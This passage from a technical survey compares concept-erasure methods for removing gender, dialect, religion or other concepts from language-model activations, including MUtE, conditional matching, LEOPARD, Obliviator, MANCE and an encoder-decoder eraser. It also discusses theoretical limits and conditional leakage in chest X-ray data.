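Here $p_i$ is the density of class $i$, $p_{i,d}$ is its density in dimension $d$ alone, and $\Omega_k$ is the region that the classifier assigns to class $k$. The penalty is large when a misrouted activation has values that are common in its own class but rare in the class whose map it receives. If a histogram gives such a value zero probability, the penalty is infinite.

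MUtE therefore sets a *density floor* of $10^{-10}$ in every histogram bin. This adds almost no probability, and it limits the penalty to roughly

$$-\epsilon_i\, D \log \alpha ,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the share of class $i$ that the classifier gets wrong and $\alpha$ is the floor. For BERT and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 177, compared with a total dependence of 0.51 in the ±0.8 example. The floor prevents an infinite penalty but doesn't guarantee a small one.

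The penalty formula is also flawed, because in the one-dimensional case it gives −0.17 for both classes, which would put them closer to the standard normal than a perfect match. The derivation ignores that the two maps can send different inputs to the same output. As a result, only experiments, and no proof, support using MUtE with an imperfect classifier.

### How well MUtE erases

The first tests used two classes of 2,000 points in two dimensions, each drawn from a different mixture of Gaussians. Saillenfest tested two distances between the classes. A probe could initially tell them apart 94% of the time at one distance and 81% at the other. After 20 passes, the probe did no better than chance in either case. The points that the classifier had mislabeled were visible as stray artifacts, and their counterfactuals had moved roughly opposite to the correct direction.

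The main tests used four text datasets:

| Dataset | Embedding | Dimensions | Concept | Classes | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | GloVe | 300 | Gender | 3 | 100 |
| Biographies | BERT | 768 | Gender | 2 | 70 |
| Tweets | DeepMoji | 300 | Dialect | 2 | 150 |
| Online comments | GPT-4 | 512 | Religion | 5 | 150 |

BERT needed far fewer passes than the 385 required for an exact Gaussian match because principal axes are more efficient than random ones, and because erasure only requires the classes to match each other, not to match a standard normal distribution. A probe also can't detect very small differences, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

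MUtE reduced a neural-network probe's accuracy to about that of always guessing the largest class on all four datasets, and came closer to that level than the competing erasers. The probe scored 53.2% on the biographies and 50.2% on the tweets. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger's earlier eraser had lowered it further, to 65.5%, and left the gender probe at 55.9%.

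The table compares MUtE with two erasers that train neural networks, FaRM and KRaM. The gap is the typical difference between the two classes in how often a classifier correctly recognizes each occupation or sentiment.

| Eraser | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Sentiment accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 0.164 | 75.8% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 73.3% | 0.079 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 73.1% | 0.084 |
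| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 71.0% | 0.094 |

On the biographies, MUtE kept far more information about occupations than the other two, but its gap was slightly larger. On the tweets, it had lower accuracy and a larger gap than either of them.

The biographies also provide evidence that some information about gender survived. If the erased activations were independent of gender, an occupation classifier would predict each occupation equally often for women and men. The differences between these rates, added up over all 28 occupations, were 0.572 before erasure and still 0.391 after it. Since 53.5% of the biographies belong to the larger class, a person who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender with an accuracy of at least

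$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{0.391}{2} - (0.535-0.465)\Big) \approx 56.3\%.$$

The gender probe had access to the whole activation but reached only 53.2%, so it must have missed something. The probes trained for at most 20 epochs, which may have been too few. The 70 rounds of fitting may also match the classes' distributions more closely on the training biographies than on new ones, leaving little for a probe to learn from the training biographies.

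Erasing gender barely changed how well similarity between word embeddings matched human ratings of word similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.70 before erasure and 0.71 after. The correlation was 0.53 after FaRM and 0.33 after KRaM. Each word's nearest neighbors changed much more. Of the 1% of words nearest to a given word, only 19% were still among its nearest 1% after erasure, compared with 13% for FaRM and 10% for KRaM. Some of this change is intended, because words that are close partly due to gender should move apart.

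MUtE takes little time to fit because it doesn't use gradient descent, but applying it means repeating every pass. For BERT, the 70 rotation matrices and their histograms contain about 149 million numbers, more than BERT's roughly 110 million weights. Saillenfest trained a small neural network to imitate the full map. The network processed the test biographies in 2.1 seconds instead of 18.7, with similar results for occupations, fairness and the gender probe.

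### Counterfactual activations and texts

The counterfactual edit can reduce bias without erasing anything from the activations a classifier uses. Saillenfest trained occupation classifiers on 50,000 original activations plus a counterfactual of each, so every biography appeared in a female and a male version. The gap fell from 0.171 to 0.105, while accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Counterfactuals from the Gaussian transport map gave a similar gap of 0.099 but a lower accuracy of 73.3%. On the tweets, MUtE's counterfactuals reduced the gap from 0.155 to 0.109, compared with 0.144 for the Gaussian map, with no clear loss of accuracy.

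The test that decoded mean-shifted embeddings back into text also covered the Gaussian map and a version of MUtE that used the true classes and only four passes. The table gives the share of gendered words that matched the new gender, along with two measures of how similar the decoded text is to a version of the biography in which a simple rule had swapped those words. BLEU (0 to 100) measures shared wording, and BERTScore (maximum 1) measures similarity of meaning.

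| Edit | Gendered words switched | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 46% | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian map | 65% | 60.5 | 0.97 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 | 0.93 |
| Linear imitation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 | 0.93 |
| None (embedding of the swapped text) | 98% | 78.7 | 0.98 |

MUtE switched far more of the gendered words than the simpler edits did, but preserved much less of the wording. Saillenfest argues that these edits score well on wording because they barely change the text. That explains only part of the difference, since the embeddings of the swapped texts scored highest on both measures. MUtE also altered unrelated facts. In one example, it correctly changed a mathematician's pronoun from "he" to "she", but also moved her doctorate from the University of South Carolina to "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

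The linear imitation switched more words than MUtE did, so MUtE's advantage over the Gaussian map, which is also linear, does not depend on a nonlinear edit.

### Matching each dimension given the earlier ones

Dependence can also be removed in a single pass, without rotations, if the map for each dimension takes the earlier dimensions into account. Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, proposed this to correct the weakness in Feldman and colleagues' repair, and published the final version in 2019. Their method puts the dimensions in some order and matches the first one as usual. It then ranks each later value among inputs that have the same class and the same adjusted values so far:

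$$\tilde x_j = Q_j\Big(F_j\big(x_j \,\big|\, z,\ \tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_{j-1}\big)\Big).$$

Here $z$ is the class, $F_j$ is the CDF of dimension $j$ among such inputs, and $Q_j$ is the target's quantile function. The ranks are evenly spread whatever the class and earlier values are, so the new value is independent of both the class and the earlier values together. Applying this argument to each dimension in turn shows that the complete adjusted activation is independent of the class.

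In the Gaussian classes with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, the first dimension stays the same. The second becomes $(x_2 - 0.8x_1)/0.6$ in one class and $(x_2 + 0.8x_1)/0.6$ in the other. Both classes then have two independent standard normal dimensions, so one pass erases the class completely. The average squared movement is 0.8, twice the minimum for complete erasure. Reversing the order of the dimensions would change only the first.

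The order of the dimensions is arbitrary in theory but affects the result in practice. Johndrow and Lum put the variables with the most complicated distributions first, where they are easier to model. The method also makes the adjusted dimensions independent of one another, which removes even correlations that were the same in every class. *Knothe's transport*, the general form of this construction, can keep these shared correlations by matching each dimension to the target's distribution given the earlier dimensions.

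Johndrow and Lum compared conditional matching with separate matching on 10,000 simulated cases. Each case had two variables, one of which depended on the other differently in each class. After separate matching, a model's predictions still had a much longer upper tail for one class than for the other. Conditional matching made the two distributions of predictions nearly equal.

They then applied it to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to remove information about race from age, sex and four tallies of earlier offenses. Models that predicted rearrest from the adjusted records gave nearly the same distribution of risk for each race and were only slightly less accurate.

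With six variables, researchers could choose a regression model for each conditional distribution and check its fit. BERT's last dimension would need a distribution conditional on the 767 others. No two biographies have the same values for all 767, and even splitting each dimension into high and low values creates more than $10^{230}$ groups. A model therefore has to infer almost all of the conditional distribution, and any error can leave information about the class behind.

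*Coupling blocks*, a component of some generative models, are a compromise between the two approaches. Each block reshapes half of the dimensions based on the values of the other half, and a rotation then mixes them. *On the Convergence Rate of Gaussianization with Random Rotations* cites proofs that 48 blocks are enough to match a Gaussian exactly in any number of dimensions, and that near the target each block at least halves the remaining divergence on average. Per-dimension matching needs about 267 passes to halve the divergence in BERT's 768 dimensions. However, each coupling block has to learn how one half depends on the other, an estimation problem that sorting one dimension at a time avoids.

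## Erasers that target every kind of dependence

Estimating how each of BERT's dimensions depends on all the others is impractical. Four recent erasers avoid that step by training a map to reduce a single measure of how much the whole activation reveals about the class. This measure also reflects differences between classes in how dimensions vary together, which per-dimension matching ignores. The four erasers need class labels only for fitting, while per-dimension matching needs the label of each new input.

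| Method | What it measures | What it changes | Label needed at use? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-dimension matching | Each dimension's distribution | Each value separately | Yes, true or predicted | Little, but joint differences remain |
| LEOPARD | Distance between whole class distributions | Deletes directions | No | Everything in those directions |
| Obliviator | Dependence between activation and class | Replaces the activation | No | The original dimensions and some content |
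| MANCE | Predictions of a nonlinear probe | Moves each activation in small steps | No | Speed, and some content |
| Encoder-decoder | Dependence on the class, and reconstruction error | Replaces the activation | No | The original dimensions and whatever it can't rebuild |

### LEOPARD deletes directions until the classes agree

Saillenfest and Lemberger compare classes with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two activations are. Their kernel is a sum of Gaussian kernels, $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equal 1 for identical activations and approach 0 for distant ones. If $x$ and $x'$ come from one class and $y$ and $y'$ from the other, then

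$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

With these kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the eight invented biographies, a single kernel with $\sigma = 1$ gives an average similarity of 0.39 within each gender and 0.20 between genders, so the squared MMD is about 0.4. Per-dimension matching leaves it at 0.4, but deleting either of each biography's two numbers brings it to zero.

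LEOPARD searches for such deletions by gradient descent. It learns a projection that keeps $r$ perpendicular directions and removes the rest, and applies the same projection to every input. A smaller $r$ hides the class better but destroys more information. Because the MMD doesn't specifically target the class means, a cascaded version applies LEACE first.

Deletion can remove dependence of any order. In the example where the product of three dimensions reveals the class, dropping any one of them erases the class. But deletion changes the activations a lot. For the two Gaussian classes with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, dropping one dimension erases the class with an average squared movement of 1.0, compared with 0.4 for QLEACE.

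On BERT's activations for the biographies, LEOPARD kept more information about occupations than FaRM and KRaM did at a similar level of gender leakage (chance is 53.5%).

| Eraser | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 directions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 directions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |

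It did worse on the tweets. Even after it removed all but 15 of the 300 directions, a probe still recognized the dialect 57.2% of the time, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. With either FaRM or KRaM, dialect recognition was 53.7% and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear maps, which may have to delete a large subspace when the network encodes a concept nonlinearly.

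### Obliviator reduces dependence in steps

Obliviator, the eraser that Akbari and colleagues developed, can bend the activation space instead of only deleting directions. It measures dependence with the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC),

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(KHLH),$$

where $K$ lists the similarities between all pairs of activations, $L$ lists those between their labels, and $H$ subtracts averages. With two classes of fixed size and the same kernel, this is a constant multiple of the squared MMD. LEOPARD and Obliviator therefore measure nearly the same thing, and differ mainly in the maps they can learn.

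Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, learns to lower the HSIC between its output and the class. At the same time, it tries to raise the HSIC between its output and both the original activation and the round's input. If task labels such as occupations are available for fitting, it can include those too.
2. An eigenvalue calculation finds smooth functions of the output that vary strongly with this useful information but have no covariance with the class. Their values become the input to the next round.

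The rounds matter because a single encoder trained on the same objective did not erase gender. Accuracy on gender and occupation fell at first, then stalled. On BERT, the full procedure took about eight minutes to bring the gender probe close to chance without using occupation labels. Two-thirds of that time was spent lowering the probe's accuracy from 60% to chance.

Akbari and colleagues also show that a probe can easily miss a concept. On the output of one single-step encoder, a neural-network probe performed at chance, while a support vector machine, another kind of nonlinear classifier, reached about 80%. After the eigenvalue step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural network did about as well as the support vector machine. They therefore report the best result from ten probes. On the biographies in the same setting, that result was still 8 points above chance for the best competing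 eraser.

Their fairness results suggest that Obliviator didn't remove gender completely either. After erasure, the shares of women and men assigned to each occupation still differed by an average of 0.0147 across the 28 occupations, down from 0.0204. These differences add up to 0.41. By the same calculation as for MUtE, someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess gender with at least 56.6% accuracy, about three points better than chance.

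### MANCE keeps edits near natural activations

*MANCE* starts from the idea that the activations of real inputs occupy a small, structured part of the space. An edit that moves activations out of this region may damage other information.

The method trains a nonlinear probe and finds, for each activation, the direction of change that most affects the probe's prediction. It then finds the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the probe's direction that lies along them. Each step moves the activation by at most a tenth of its average distance to those neighbors. The method repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight rounds.

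MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ adds CovMatch to reduce differences in covariance. The output has as many dimensions as the input, so researchers can feed it back into the network, which generally isn't possible with Obliviator's output.

The main text experiments covered 13 language models and three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each of the 39 settings, the researchers considered only the steps that kept the drop in accuracy on a control task within a fixed limit, and chose the one with the least leakage. For gender, the control task was predicting occupation. The table gives average leakage in percentage points above chance. The counts show how many settings came within half a point of chance, out of those that met the limit.

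| Eraser | Leakage, budget of 1 point | At chance | Leakage, budget of 3 points | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 12 of 30 | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 2.0 | 20 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 1.0 | 25 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |
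| MANCE++ without the local constraint | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |

Gender was the hardest of the three concepts. MANCE++ reached chance on 3 of the 13 models with a budget of one point and on 12 with a budget of five, while Obliviator reached it on none. For sycophancy, LEACE alone was enough.

The near-zero leakage is probably an underestimate. The researchers chose the best step using the same 2,400 test examples that measured leakage. The sampling error for that many examples is about one point, so choosing among 60 steps favors those where the probe happened to score at chance. The probe was also small and trained for at most 200 steps, a much weaker test than the best of ten probes. The figures for Obliviator also conflict with another table in the paper, which shows it meeting the one-point budget in only 13 settings, with no leakage in any of them.

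The version without the local constraint used a fixed step size, so it also lacked the individual limit on how far each activation could move. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of following natural directions from the benefit of the limit.

### A decoder that receives the class separately

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed a simpler objective than Obliviator's. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a code $e(x)$, and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild $x$ from the code and the class $z$. Training minimizes

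$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - d(e(x), z)\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(e(x), z).$$

The decoder receives the class separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it. The reconstruction term penalizes the loss of any other information. Erasure uses only the encoder, so new inputs don't need labels.

Simai and colleagues compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies at similar levels of gender leakage. The ranges for Obliviator reflect its versions with and without occupation labels.

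| Language model | Gender probe | Occupations, encoder-decoder | Occupations, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The encoder-decoder kept more information about occupations on every model, although it used no occupation labels. On Llama, however, the comparison is at a point where gender prediction is still about nine points above chance. On BERT, the encoder-decoder also had a better trade-off than LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM. Simai and colleagues didn't test MANCE, so these results don't show whether MANCE or the encoder-decoder is better.

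The eraser can also steer a model if the decoder is given a different class. To avoid accumulating reconstruction errors, Simai and colleagues add only the difference between the two decoded versions to the original activation. On Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered measured toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074, compared with 0.078 for MiMiC at similar relevance to the prompt.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

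The encoder-decoder's objective follows from an identity. Let $X$ be the original activation, $X'$ the erased one and $Z$ the class, and let $H$ denote entropy, the uncertainty measured in bits. If the eraser sees only $X$, and $X'$ is independent of $Z$, then

$$I(X;X') = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid X',Z).$$

The last term is zero if someone who knows the class can recover the original activation from the erased one. Perfect erasure therefore keeps at most $H(X\mid Z)$ bits. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives this bound for finite sets of activations with no activation shared between classes. In that setting, the minimum loss is the entropy of the class, which is at most one bit for two classes. An eraser that keeps more than $H(X\mid Z)$ bits leaks at least the excess as information about the class.

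An ideal eraser must hide the class completely and let someone who knows the class undo the edit. Exact per-dimension matching of continuous activations allows the edit to be undone but doesn't fully hide the class. LEOPARD aims for complete hiding, but its deletions can't be undone.

With finite sets, a deterministic eraser can meet both requirements only if the classes have the same list of probabilities. Suppose classes A and B each have two possible activations. If all four have probability 1/2 within their class, the eraser can pair them across classes and lose only the class. If the probabilities in class B are instead 3/4 and 1/4, no pairing matches them with the 1/2 and 1/2 in class A, so a deterministic eraser has to map everything to a single output, which destroys all the information.

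Randomness can avoid this total loss. Three outputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 work for both classes:

| Original activation | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Class B, first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The output doesn't reveal the class, but together with the class it determines the original activation. However, the eraser adds noise, because two of the activations can each produce either of two outputs. If only two equally likely outputs were allowed, the output would preserve at most 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of information in class B's activations.

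*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* builds its erasers from *minimum-entropy couplings*, which pair two distributions with as little randomness as possible. Finding the best coupling is computationally hard, but a fast greedy method comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum entropy. Per-dimension matching faces the same problem when a dimension has repeated values, but not when its distributions are continuous, because a reversible map can turn any continuous distribution into any other.

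The bound also gives every bit of information equal weight, so an eraser that uses an arbitrary correspondence between the classes could reach the bound and still make occupations hard to predict.

### When the concept reappears within a task label

Even complete erasure can leave the concept readable to someone who knows a related fact. *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, from November 2026, calls this *conditional leakage*. Its main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

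| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1,253 | 1,943 |
| No collapsed lung | 170 | 15,871 |

A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. An activation that helps diagnose a collapsed lung therefore also helps predict whether there is a tube. To hide the tube across all images, an eraser has to cancel this link, and the correction is detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

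For linear erasure, this follows from splitting up the covariance. For diagnosis $w$ (1 for a collapsed lung, 0 otherwise), let $p_w$ be the share of all images with that diagnosis. Among those images, let $m_w$ be the mean erased activation, $t_w$ the share with a tube, and $c_w$ the covariance between activation and tube. Equal means for the two tube classes require

$$0 = p_0c_0 + p_1c_1 + p_0p_1(t_1-t_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

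If the diagnoses still have different means, the last term isn't zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. The paper proves a similar result for complete independence, so the conflict also applies to the stronger erasers. Even an unrelated task label can expose a concept. If the task and the concept are independent fair coin flips, an activation that records only whether they match is independent of the concept but reveals it to anyone who knows the task label.

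Per-dimension matching can create this leakage where there was none. Take 100 invented images, half of them with a tube. The lung has collapsed in 40 of the 50 images with a tube and in 10 of the 50 without. One dimension is 10 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, so among patients with the same diagnosis it reveals nothing about the tube. Matching to the barycenter, with random tie-breaking, gives these expected counts:

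| Group | Value 0 | Value 5 | Value 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Overall, the images with and without a tube now have identical distributions, each with 10 images at 0, 30 at 5 and 10 at 10. But among patients with a value of 5, everyone with a collapsed lung has a tube and nobody else does.

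The best accuracy on the diagnosis falls from 100% to 70%, and no complete eraser could do better here. Any diagnosis made from a complete eraser's output would be positive equally often for patients with and without a tube, but the true rates of collapsed lung are 80% and 20%. The error rates in the two groups must therefore add up to at least 60%, an average of 30%.

Akbari and colleagues saw a related loss on tweets. When they reduced the dialect probe's accuracy to 55%, sentiment accuracy was 74.5% if dialect and sentiment were unrelated, but 57.8% if 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. They attribute the loss to biased estimates of dependence, but complete erasure would also cap sentiment accuracy at 70% on tweets with this skew.

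For the X-rays, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes TC-LEACE, which removes the covariance with the tube separately within each diagnosis. It combines these corrections into one affine map, so new images need no labels. The scores below are the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
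|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Diagnosis, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would have passed an ordinary check, because its 0.804 is below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. Among patients with the same diagnosis, TC-LEACE hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, and it preserved the diagnosis much better for linear probes. Much of the remaining leakage comes from nonlinear information, which neither method targets.

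A third eraser subtracts the difference in class means, using the true tube label of every image, so it is a simple class-specific map. It made matters worse across three image encoders, raising a neural network's score for the tube within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 above its score on the unedited activations. Quantile maps are also class-specific, so they may carry the same risk, though the study didn't test them.

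Matching separately within each diagnosis would avoid the problem in the invented example, because within a diagnosis the dimension has the same value with and without a tube. But applying the quantile maps would then require both labels for every new image, and there would be little data to fit the maps for the rarest group. That group has 170 images, so even if the images are independent, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees only that its 768 estimated CDFs are within about 0.17 of the true ones.
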